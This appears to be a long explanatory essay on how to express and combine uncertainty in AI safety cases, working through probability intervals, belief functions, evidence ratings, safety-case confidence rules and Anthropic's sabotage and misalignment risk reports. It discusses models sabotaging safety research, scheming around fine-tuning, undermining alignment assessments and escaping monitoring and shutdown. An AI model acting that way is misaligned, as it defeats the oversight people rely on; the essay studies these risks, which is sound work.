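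People still distinguish sure estimates from unsure ones, and Pearl, building on the work of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, explains what they mean. An estimate is unsure if something that may well be true would change it a great deal. He calls such possibilities contingencies. Suppose the panel sees a 1% chance that someone has found a reliable way round the model's safeguards. It puts the annual risk at 1 in 20 if so, and at 1 in 2,000 if not:

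0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.001

News of a bypass would raise this panel's estimate fiftyfold. Another panel might also estimate 1 in 1,000 but think that the safeguards hardly matter, so the same news would barely change its estimate. Both panels use only ordinary probabilities of events. *Higher Order Probabilities* (Kyburg, 1987) shows that a joint distribution over ordinary events can always replace higher-order probabilities.

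Pearl allows causes of the event as contingencies but excludes its consequences. If "the news reports a cyber disaster" counted as a contingency, every estimate would look very uncertain, because learning of the report would raise the probability almost to 1. A modeller still has to decide how finely to describe the causes.

A distribution over the rate gives a compact way to describe how far an estimate will move. Suppose the panel's knowledge is worth N years of observation, in the sense that N further years of data would count as much as everything it knew at the start. For a standard family of distributions, called beta distributions, the estimate after t years with k disasters is

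(0.001 × N + k) / (N + t)

| Years of observation the estimate is worth | After a disaster in the first year | After ten years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 909 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 100 | 1 in 92 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2,000 |

All three panels started with an estimate of 1 in 1,000, so they would justify the same single bet on the first year. But a regulator deciding whether to wait for more evidence should treat them differently, because waiting a year for the results of a trial can be worthwhile only if the estimate is likely to change.

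The spread also matters when many systems share the same unknown rate. Suppose a regulator licenses 1,000 systems. If each system's annual risk of disaster is known to be 1 in 1,000, independently of the rest, the chance of a year without a disaster is 37%. If instead there is a 90% chance that the risk is zero for every system and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100 for every system, the average risk is the same, but the chance of a year without a disaster is 90%. There is also a 10% chance that the systems would average about ten disasters a year.

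### An interval of probabilities

De Finetti defined a probability as a price. Someone who gives a disaster a probability of 1 in 1,000 should be willing to pay just under $1,000 for a ticket that pays $1 million if the disaster happens, and to sell the same ticket for just over $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, C. A. B. Smith questioned in 1961 whether the buying and selling prices must match, and Peter Walley built a full theory in which they need not match.

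*Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) treats the ends of a probability interval as betting rates. Suppose a ticket pays $1 million if the event happens. A panel that reports "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" would buy the ticket for less than $100 and sell it for more than $10,000. At prices in between, it makes no commitment. Walley rejects the common reading of the interval as limits on an unknown true probability, on the grounds that most problems have no such number. Unlike a distribution, an interval gives the middle of the range no more weight than the ends.

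A reader can use the interval to calculate limits on expected losses. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is between $1 million and $100 million a year. Going by expected cost alone, a safeguard that removes the risk is worth buying at $500,000 a year but not at $200 million. At $20 million a year, the interval is too wide to show whether the safeguard is worth buying.

Intervals are also useful when nobody knows how two failures are connected. If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 1,000, the chance that both fail together is anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000, by a rule given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). The Reactor Safety Study sometimes replaced such a range with a single compromise figure, whereas an analyst using intervals would have kept the whole range in later calculations.

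Walley argues that the ends of an interval need not be as tight as possible, in reply to the common objection that an interval requires two exact numbers from someone who could not defend one. A historian can safely say that Aristotle lived between 400 and 300 BC without knowing when he was born or died. Rough verbal judgements can also supply the ends. In Walley's example, someone says only that the home team will probably not win a football match, that a win is more likely than a draw, and that a draw is more likely than a loss. These judgements imply that the chance of a win is between one third and one half.

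The indecision at $20 million is a more serious drawback. Walley accepts it as the proper result of poor information. That fairly describes what the panel knows, but the developer must still decide whether to buy the safeguard.

A very wide interval may also never narrow. If the panel starts with every possible opinion, including some that would take a million years of data to shift, then after any realistic record some opinions will still put the probability near zero and others near one. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of interval models avoids it. One such model admits only starting opinions that carry as much weight as a fixed number of years of data, say two. The interval then runs from 0 to 1 before any data, from 0 to 0.1 after 18 years without a disaster, and from 0 to 1 in 1,000 after 1,998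 years.

The width of an interval is also an unreliable measure of how much evidence there is. Two well-informed experts who disagree, one saying 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in 100, can produce the same interval as a panel that knows almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with an example of two reliable witnesses who contradict each other about a coin, and describes the question of how to represent the amount of evidence as still open.

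### Keeping some weight for "don't know"

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory that lets an assessor leave part of their belief uncommitted. In the panel's report, 0.0001 of the weight supports a disaster, 0.99 supports no disaster, and the remaining 0.0099 is uncommitted. The belief in a disaster is the weight that directly supports it, 0.0001. Its plausibility is all the weight that does not count against it, 0.0001 + 0.0099 = 0.01. An assessor who uses an ordinary probability has to divide all the weight between the two outcomes.

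The two results match the ends of the earlier interval, and Walley shows that belief functions are mathematically a special case of his theory. Dempster's rule for combining sources distinguishes belief functions. For two independent experts, the assessor multiplies their weights, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and scales up the rest to total 1.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found that this can give badly wrong answers. Suppose one expert puts 0.999 on a quiet year and 0.001 on a disaster, while another puts 0.999 on a serious but contained attack and 0.001 on a disaster. Disaster is the only outcome both consider possible, so the rule gives it a combined weight of 1. Defenders reply that neither expert should have been so sure. If each moves 0.05 from their favoured outcome to "don't know", the combined weight on a disaster falls to about 0.001. The reply works,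 but it also shows that the answer can depend heavily on the small weight given to "don't know", which nobody measured.

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed from the same ideas, ties that reserve to an amount of evidence. An opinion has a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1, together with a base rate a, the probability one would use with no specific evidence. The overall probability is

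b + a × u

In the usual version, r observations for the claim and s against it give an uncertainty of u = 2/(r + s + 2). An uncertainty of 0.0099 is therefore equivalent to 200 years of observation, which no panel has for a new AI model. If the panel's knowledge is equivalent to 18 years without a disaster, then belief is b = 0, disbelief is d = 0.9 and uncertainty is u = 0.1. The panel then needs a base rate of 1 in 100 to get a probability of 1 in 1,000, so its choice of base rate determines the whole figure. Readers can easily see where the number comes from, but the panel still has to justify the base rate.

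Pearl has a different objection to belief functions, which is that a small uncommitted weight can coexist with an estimate that is very easy to move. Suppose a faulty machine makes 49% of its coins with two heads, 49% with two tails, and the rest fair. The chance of heads on the next toss is exactly one half, and because the probabilities are all known, the Dempster–Shafer interval shrinks to that one point. Yet a single toss would change the estimate enormously. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader criticism by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who found such methods unclear in meaning and sometimes apparently inconsistent when applied to safety cases.

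### Rating the evidence separately

In the remaining approach, the assessor leaves the probability unchanged and adds a grade for the knowledge behind it. The best-known example is from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which uses two scales.

The IPCC's 2010 guidance has a five-level confidence scale, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement about it (low, medium or high), but the guidance gives no formula for turning these two judgements into a level. Its likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities.

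| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

On this scale, yearly risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion are both "exceptionally unlikely", so a safety case would have to keep the number as well as the word. Under the guidance, authors should also give an event's likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence in the finding. An author who followed this rule strictly would report low confidence in the panel's findings on cyber disasters and give no likelihood.

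Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk analyst, asks whether the knowledge behind a probability is strong. Hafver and colleagues summarise his four conditions, all of which must hold: the assumptions are very reasonable, experts broadly agree, there is enough reliable data, and analysts understand the phenomena well enough to have models that predict them. The cyber estimate lacks at least the data and the tested models. Hafver and colleagues adapt the list for safety cases, adding that assessors should have actively looked for counter-evidence, and that someone trusted and independent should verify evidence from a source with a conflict of interest, such as a developer estimating the risk from its own product.

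The NUSAP system (numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree), which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz published in 1990, has a finer scale. For the pedigree, assessors typically score an estimate from 0 to 4 on questions such as how directly it measures the quantity of interest, how good the data are, how rigorous the method was, and whether anyone has checked the result independently. The relay from the earlier example, with 100,000 recorded demands, would score close to 4 for data quality. A panel's educated guess about cyber disasters would score about 1 for data quality and 0 for independent checking.

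A reader can calculate little from a rating. Given "1 in 1,000, weak evidence", they cannot tell whether 1 in 50 is a serious possibility. Ratings do help a modeller decide what to study next, since the estimates most worth improving are those with a poor pedigree and a large effect on the total. Hafver and colleagues show how to convert their ratings into probabilities, with one half representing complete ignorance, but warn against doing so because it would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. That is a good reason not to multiply a rating into a risk figure, but a regulator who has to compare the risk with a limit still needs a range or a distribution beside the rating. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, likewise argue that no single measure can express confidence in a safety case.

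### How a small doubt can dominate the risk

Engineers often want one cautious number to use in a larger calculation. At Sizewell B, the software-based protection system originally had to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of at most 1 in 10,000, and nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. Bishop and colleagues recall some people reasoning that if they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true value.

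To see when this works, suppose an assessor has confidence c that the pfd is at most b. The probability of failure on the next demand is the average pfd over everything the assessor thinks possible:

c × (average pfd if the claim is true) + (1 − c) × (average pfd if the claim is false)

If the claim is true, the average pfd cannot exceed b. If it is false, the assessor has set no limit except that a probability cannot exceed 1. The chance of failure can therefore be as high as

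cb + (1 − c)

With c = 0.99 and b = 0.0001, this gives 0.000099 + 0.01, or about 0.0101. An assessor who is 99% sure that the probability is at most 1 in 10,000 can therefore guarantee only about 1 in 99, which is about a hundred times the claimed limit and ten times the supposedly cautious figure of 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of the result comes from the 1% doubt, so claiming a lower limit would barely help. Even with b = 0, the result is 0.01. Bishop and colleagues calculate that the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure of the 1 in 10,000 limit to guarantee 1 in 1,000.

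By the same calculation, if the panel is 99% sure that the annual risk of the cyber disaster is at most 1 in 1,000, the chance of it happening in the coming year could still be as high as 1.1%, or about 1 in 91.

An obvious objection is that a system that misses its target is very unlikely to fail every time. Bishop and colleagues themselves consider the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone. If the assessor can justify an average pfd of M for the cases where the claim is false, the bound becomes

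cb + (1 − c)M

| Average pfd if the claim is false (M) | Bound with c = 0.99 and b = 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0101 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 0.00011 |

At M = 0.01 the bound is only twice the original claim. But the improvement depends entirely on M, and an assessor needs more than the belief that total failure is implausible to justify a particular value.

Testing can give an assessor reason to lower the worst-case probability of failure, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one test. Bishop and colleagues calculate this bound for an assessor who is 99% sure that the pfd is at most 0.0005. The bound starts at 0.0105, falls to 0.0030 after one success, and reaches 0.00057 after 50. It never falls below 0.0005, however many tests the system passes, unless the assessor also assigns some probability to the system having no faults.

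A new AI model has no such supply of tests for its yearly risk of disaster, because years before its release do not count. One year without a disaster would cut the panel's worst case from 1.1% to about 0.35%, but only if attackers next year are no more capable or determined than they were this year.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Doubt can also concern the reasoning that produced the number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

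P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This has the same form as the residual-doubt formula, with the soundness of the argument in place of the truth of the claim. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in a million to the probability of catastrophe, which makes the total a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering that figure further would make no practical difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. With the same two 1 in 1,000 chances, the total probability would still be 1 in a million.

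A risk can be smaller than the chance that the argument used to estimate it is wrong, because a flawed argument does not make catastrophe certain. In the example, the revised risk of 1 in a million is a thousand times smaller than the chance of a flaw. People sometimes generalize from the example to a rule that no probability can be trusted if it is smaller than the chance that its argument is wrong. That rule holds for the reported figure of 1 in a billion, but it is too strict as a minimum for the risk itself.

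Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all received the same scrutiny as those in leading journals. Retraction misses many flaws, but biomedical papers may also be a poor guide to safety analyses. A closer example is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, which relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however rare such planets were, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Their corrected analysis still put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year.

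The hard part is therefore estimating the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that few people would know what value to choose for the Large Hadron Collider. They calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think nobody should assume a chance that low without a substantive argument. One reasonable starting point is the probability of catastrophe that a careful reader would have given before seeing the safety argument, since a failed argument for safety is not normally evidence of danger.

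Another objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this holds for ordinary probabilities, but an estimate below 1 in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take such reports at face value, a reported risk of 1 in a billion rises to about 1 in 10 million.

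The panel's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is much larger, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw could at most double it. But a chain of judgements about hackers is far more likely to be wrong than a calculation in physics. Ord and colleagues suggest judging separately whether the background theory is adequate, the model built on it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. If the panel gives these probabilities of 95%, 80% and 99%, its argument has about a 75% chance of being sound. Assuming an annual risk of 1 in 100 if the argument is unsound, the overall risk is 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01, or a little over 3 in 1,000. A separate argument for the same conclusion would reduce the doubt if it did not share the first one's mistakes.

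## How does doubt about the parts add up to doubt about the whole case?

The panel was 95% confident in its theory, 80% in its model and 99% in its calculations, and multiplying these gave about 75% for its whole argument. A full safety case has far more parts. Assessors who want a figure for the whole case have mostly used one of two simple rules, both of which apply when a claim holds only if all the claims supporting it are true.

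The product rule multiplies the confidence in each claim:

confidence in the whole = c₁ × c₂ × ... × cₙ

This is exact if the claims are independent.

The other rule adds up the doubts, where each doubt d is 1 − c:

doubt in the whole ≤ d₁ + d₂ + ... + dₙ

The whole fails only if at least one part is false. Adding the doubts counts some possibilities twice, namely those in which two parts are false together, so the sum can be too high but never too low. It therefore gives a worst case however the claims are related. (Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions, but Bloomfield and Rushby show that it needs none.)

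For the panel, the doubts about the three parts add up to 26%, so confidence in the whole case is at least 74%, almost the same as the product of the confidences in the parts. If the three parts were true or false together, confidence in the whole case could be as high as 80%, the figure for the weakest part.

### Seven parts of a cyber case

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a fragment of a cyber-misuse case. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the case relies on noticing such attacks after release and withdrawing the model. The fragment's claim is that this would take at most seven days. Each of its three steps has one figure for how well the evidence supports it and another for a condition on that evidence, such as whether a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. A seventh figure covers the assumption that no time is lost between steps.

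| Part of the claim | Support from evidence | Confidence in the condition | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The model goes offline within one more day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No delay between steps | | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The product of all seven figures is 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, which is more than 1, so under the sum-of-doubts rule the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. These inputs were only illustrations, so it is more useful to calculate how much confidence each part needs for 95% overall. If all seven parts deserve equal confidence, each needs 99.29% under the sum-of-doubts rule (1 − 0.05/7) or 99.27% under the product rule (the seventh root of 0.95). With fifty parts, each would need about 99.9%.

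It is hard to see how an assessor could justify a figure of 99.3%. By the rule of three, supporting it from a track record would require about 420 similar claims, all of which turned out to be true. One of the claims here is that executives would take a profitable product offline within a day, and no developer has a record of 420 such decisions.

Both rules also penalise thoroughness. If the developer simply forgot to mention possible delays between steps, the product would rise from 0.17 to 0.22.

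### A panel of fifty language models

Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they ran a Delphi exercise with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the copies 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The exercise stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave the most weight to copies whose answers had varied least between rounds.

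The researchers tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and with known outcomes. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's forecasters and was better calibrated. It also tended to be wrong more often where its members disagreed, although that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

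The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters, or specific reasons for doubt, in the published template for a cyber case. (The seven figures in the fragment did not come from the panel.) The panel gave seven of the defeaters probabilities between 62% and 73%. For example, it gave 69% to the claim that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and 67% to the claim that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

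That makes the figures reproducible, as intended, but fifty copies of one model can all make the same mistake. The validation also has limits. A forecaster who used the overall share of "yes" answers as the probability for every question would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. And the Metaculus questions had definite outcomes by a set date, unlike a defeater such as "aggregated scores miss real capabilities". For now, Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to do this work, perhaps with help from models.

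They think confidence in a completed cyber case could easily fall to zero under these rules, and they leave open whether any practical method could reach the level of confidence that catastrophic harms would require. They see it as more realistic for developers and regulators to aim for a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of the care taken to reduce them.

### What the rules leave out

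Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed both rules for Assurance 2.0, but in a December 2025 report, revised in March 2026, they stopped recommending them for general use. Under either rule, confidence shrinks at every step up the argument, so the main claim always ends up with very little. The result also hardly depends on what the argument is. Logic joins subclaims with "and", whether they deal with different hazards or check the same thing in different ways. The product rule therefore lowers confidence when a second check of the same thing is added, although that check ought to raise it.

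Their new method counts the scenarios in which the claim would be false, called concerns, and weights each by its probability. The assessor estimates how much of the weighted total each subclaim eliminates, and the formula for combining these estimates depends on how the eliminated concerns overlap.

Suppose an engineer wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, in which software examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods miss problems independently, the doubts multiply:

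doubt in the whole = d₁ × d₂ × ... × dₙ

Multiplying doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the diversity case. The product rule, which multiplies the confidences instead (95% × 90%), would have given 85.5%.

They then multiply the 99.5% by their confidence that the methods really are diverse. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is lower than testing alone gave. That seems too harsh, because testing would still justify 95% even if the static analysis added nothing. Averaging over the two possibilities, that the methods are diverse or that they aren't, gives about 99% (0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%).

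In the partitioned case, each subclaim covers a separate situation, and the assessor averages the confidence using each situation's share of the total risk, w:

confidence in the whole = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ... + wₙcₙ

Suppose one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, another alone for 30%, and everything else for 10%. If confidence in the three corresponding subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the average weighted by share of risk is 90.5%.

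This average is right if exactly one of the situations will arise and the claim is that the system will cope with it. If the claim is that the system would cope with all of them, an assessor can be at most 80% sure of it, because the whole claim cannot be more probable than its least probable part. A developer who claims that a model poses no unacceptable risk from cyber, chemical or biological misuse is claiming all three things, so an average would overstate the claim's probability.

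Sometimes one subclaim eliminates every concern that the others do, so the others add nothing. The combined confidence is then the highest of the individual figures. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this containment case except as a cautious fallback when nobody can show that two checks are independent.

In the cumulative case, each step depends on the success of the ones before it, and the assessor multiplies conditional probabilities, as in an event tree. In the shutdown fragment, for example, the probability of taking the model offline is conditional on somebody having detected the attack and updated the case, so the product rule is exact. The new method therefore does not help the fragment, and each of its seven parts still needs a probability of about 99.3%.

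Bloomfield and Rushby compare the formulas on three subclaims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation unknown (sum of doubts) | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent (product) | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the last (cumulative, with conditional figures of 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
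| Separate situations with 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk (partitioned) | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
| One covers the others (contained) | highest of the three | 0.9 |
| Independent checks on the same thing (diverse) | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

The doubt falls from 45% in the top row to 0.3% in the bottom row, a factor of 150, though the evidence for the three subclaims is the same. A developer can gain far more by arguing that three checks are independent than by improving any one of them, so that argument deserves the closest review. The 27 programs that kept failing on the same inputs are a reason to doubt claims of independence. Three tests of a model's hacking ability could likewise fail together if they all rely on one method of getting the model to perform at its best.

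### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Many other methods exist, and two NASA researchers looked for flaws in a dozen of them. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; shorter journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway complained that the inventors of such methods rarely tested them in experiments or against historical cases. Most offered a worked example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples until the answers were no longer plausible.

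One of the methods they criticized was averaging the confidence in each subclaim. Suppose a claim has two subclaims, with confidence of 95% and 50%. The average is 72.5%. If an assessor splits the stronger subclaim into ten smaller ones and gives each 95%, the average becomes (10 × 95% + 50%)/11, or 90.9%, a rise of 18 points even though nobody has learned anything about the system.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived. They reply that a partitioned argument should follow natural divisions, and that a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole campaign. The jump came from giving all eleven subclaims equal weight. A simpler answer, based on their own formula, is to weight each subclaim by its share of the risk. If the two original subclaims each carried half the risk, the ten pieces should carry 5% of it each and the weak subclaim should still carry 50%,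 which gives 72.5% again. But the assessor then has to justify the weights, which are also judgements.

Another counterexample concerns an argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list. In the method being criticized, cutting confidence that the list is complete from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby instead multiply by confidence in the list, so the same change lowers confidence in safety from 76.5% to 0.009%.

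The hardest example for Bloomfield and Rushby has twenty subclaims, nineteen at 99% and one at 1%. A plain average is still 94%. They concede that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They respond that in Assurance 2.0 an assessor must judge every subclaim to be true before anyone does this calculation, so a subclaim at 1% would stop the process.

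This works for a subclaim at 1%. It works less well for one at 70%, because some assessors would accept it as true and others would not. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for acceptance. It also doesn't answer the complaint about missing tests, since Bloomfield and Rushby argue from worked examples too. In 19 interviews with practitioners that Barrett and colleagues summarise, 13 people took a negative view of quantitative methods and one took a positive view.

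Researchers are still looking for ways to calculate confidence in a whole case. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes a way to carry belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately through the whole argument.

### Removing doubts one at a time

The alternative is to work through the reasons for doubt without putting a number on confidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, sets indefeasibility as the standard, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

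The assessor first checks whether the argument is logically sound. Each claim must follow from the ones below it, and the evidence at the bottom must be strong enough for the assessor to treat the lowest claims as true. The strength of a test result as evidence depends on how much likelier the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. High confidence after the test is not enough, because the assessor may have been just as confident before it. For example, a model's failure on forty hacking exercises is weak evidence that it lacks dangerous hacking skills if a dangerous model would probably have failed them too.

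Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to think that a claim is false, that the evidence is poor, or that the evidence doesn't support the claim. In the shutdown fragment, the evidence for the last step is a successful drill. The defeater is that managers under commercial pressure might not follow the procedure in a real emergency. Until somebody resolves it, the claim about going offline and every claim above it have no support, however good the rest of the case is.

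The developer can resolve a defeater in three ways:

- Refute it with evidence, for example a record of costly shutdowns that managers did carry out.
- Change the system or its setting, for example by giving an independent body authority over the shutdown.
- Accept it as a residual doubt, after showing that the risk it leaves is small enough.

Residual doubts can also accumulate. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten minor unresolved warnings from a code analyser might be acceptable, but a hundred would not.

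Hafver and colleagues use no numbers. They mark each claim true, false or uncertain, and if the justification for a step is false or uncertain, the conclusion becomes uncertain. Their example is software that looks for cracks in photographs, which the developer claims is as good as an expert. The software matches experts who examine the same photographs, but experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure itself. This one unresolved objection, or defeater, makes the main claim uncertain. Under this rule, nineteen good subclaims can't outweigh a bad one, but a trivial uncertainty has the same effect as a fatal one. The method had not been tried on real cases when they published it.

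The people writing a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they may also miss doubts that need to be resolved. Barrett and colleagues compare them to defence lawyers, whose bias does little harm if a prosecutor works just as hard on the other side. They recommend having people from elsewhere in the company challenge the case, followed by outsiders. In one example they cite, external reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident.

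Even a diligent search covers only the doubts that somebody thinks of. Barrett and colleagues describe how the method becomes circular for novel cyberattacks. Nobody can foresee such attacks, so the case relies on monitoring, which may miss them. To accept this residual doubt, the developer has to estimate the risk from attacks that nobody can foresee.

### What the calculations are good for

Assurance 2.0 puts numbers last because a number can hide a gap in the reasoning, as the twenty subclaims showed. But once an argument has passed the earlier stages, calling it "sound" does not distinguish a claim that barely qualified from one that is almost certain. The slides *Confidence Measures* limit calculated doubt to tracking the strong and weak parts of an argument, comparing arguments, and assessing residual risks, and exclude it from overall decisions.

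The shutdown fragment shows why comparing improvements is safer than relying on the total. Barrett and colleagues suppose that refuting a doubt about monitoring would raise one figure from 0.6 to 0.85, while refuting the doubt about managers would raise another from 0.8 to 0.9. The first change raises the total from 0.17 to 0.25 and the second raises it to 0.20, so monitoring is the better place to start. Under the product rule, the total rises by 42% or 12.5% whatever the other figures are, so an assessor can get the other figures badly wrong and still rank the two improvements correctly.

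They also rank defeaters for investigation by adding the probability that each one holds to the gain from refuting it, then dividing by the effort required. Monitoring again comes first, with 1.38 against 0.85. This formula is doubtful because a defeater with no effect on the case could still score highly if it were probable and easy to check.

Where the parts depend on each other in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of what influences what, with probabilities attached. In their example, a faulty program has a 33% chance of passing its tests. By exploring the network, they find that much of the problem comes from the test oracle, the reference that decides whether each output is correct. Requiring a specification that is easy to test improves the oracle and cuts the chance to 13%. They admit that they made up the input probabilities, but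 the exercise would still lead an engineer who had never thought about the oracle to examine it.

None of these methods can produce the figures for the argument's lowest-level claims, reveal a missing branch, or settle how much confidence is enough. Even a trustworthy 95% confidence in the argument would not be a probability of safety, because the harm might not happen if the argument failed, and might happen even if it held. To turn that confidence into a risk with the residual-doubt formula, the assessor also has to judge how likely the harm would be if the case were wrong.

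## How have AI developers justified their risk estimates so far?

In October 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a practice version of a risk report that its safety policy might later require. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk that the models then in use, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Longer reports followed in February and August 2026. They draw on many measurements but also give their final ratings in words, so their conclusions depend mostly on the argument that links the measurements to the ratings.

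### The February ratings

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February rated four kinds of catastrophe.

| Source of risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model with high-stakes access | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

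Only the last rating separates the level of risk from the quality of the knowledge behind it.

To interpret "very low", a reader needs to know what event it describes. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. For sabotage, it focused on cases in which a model makes such a catastrophe much more likely, for example by half or more, perhaps by altering the results of safety research. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 5% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, so sabotage that raised this by half would add 2.5 percentage points. A "very low" probability of such sabotage could mean 1 in 100, which would make the added risk 1 in 4,000, or 1 in 10,000, which would make it 1 in 400,000.

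Anthropic described two extreme cases to show how it thinks about the likelihood of serious sabotage. It considered sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people stayed heavily involved in reviewing that work. It considered sabotage highly plausible if models ran important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. Claude Opus 4.6, the main model under review, fell between the two cases because it was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a specialist hours.

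Anthropic supported its "very low" risk rating with four claims. Experience with earlier models and with training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. An alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits for unwanted goals, found no coherent ones. Anthropic also argued that the model could not have undermined that assessment, and that it had little ability to reason invisibly or carry out long tasks. Tests inform all four claims, but no formula connects the test scores to the rating.

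Anthropic committed to judging each risk in two ways: how much its own models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and how large the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A company can do well on the first measure in an industry that does badly on the second. Anthropic then concluded that its work so far passes a cost-benefit test for society, because that work keeps the company in a position to do useful things. A regulator would want to know how much risk those benefits could justify, which a verbal rating doesn't show.

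### How the August report divides the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers the company's models up to 15 July 2026. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which was slightly better overall. The report replaces the heading "sabotage" with "misalignment in high-stakes settings", where misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

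This time Anthropic wrote the risk as a sum:

risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + routes to harm not on the list + deliberately engineered misalignment

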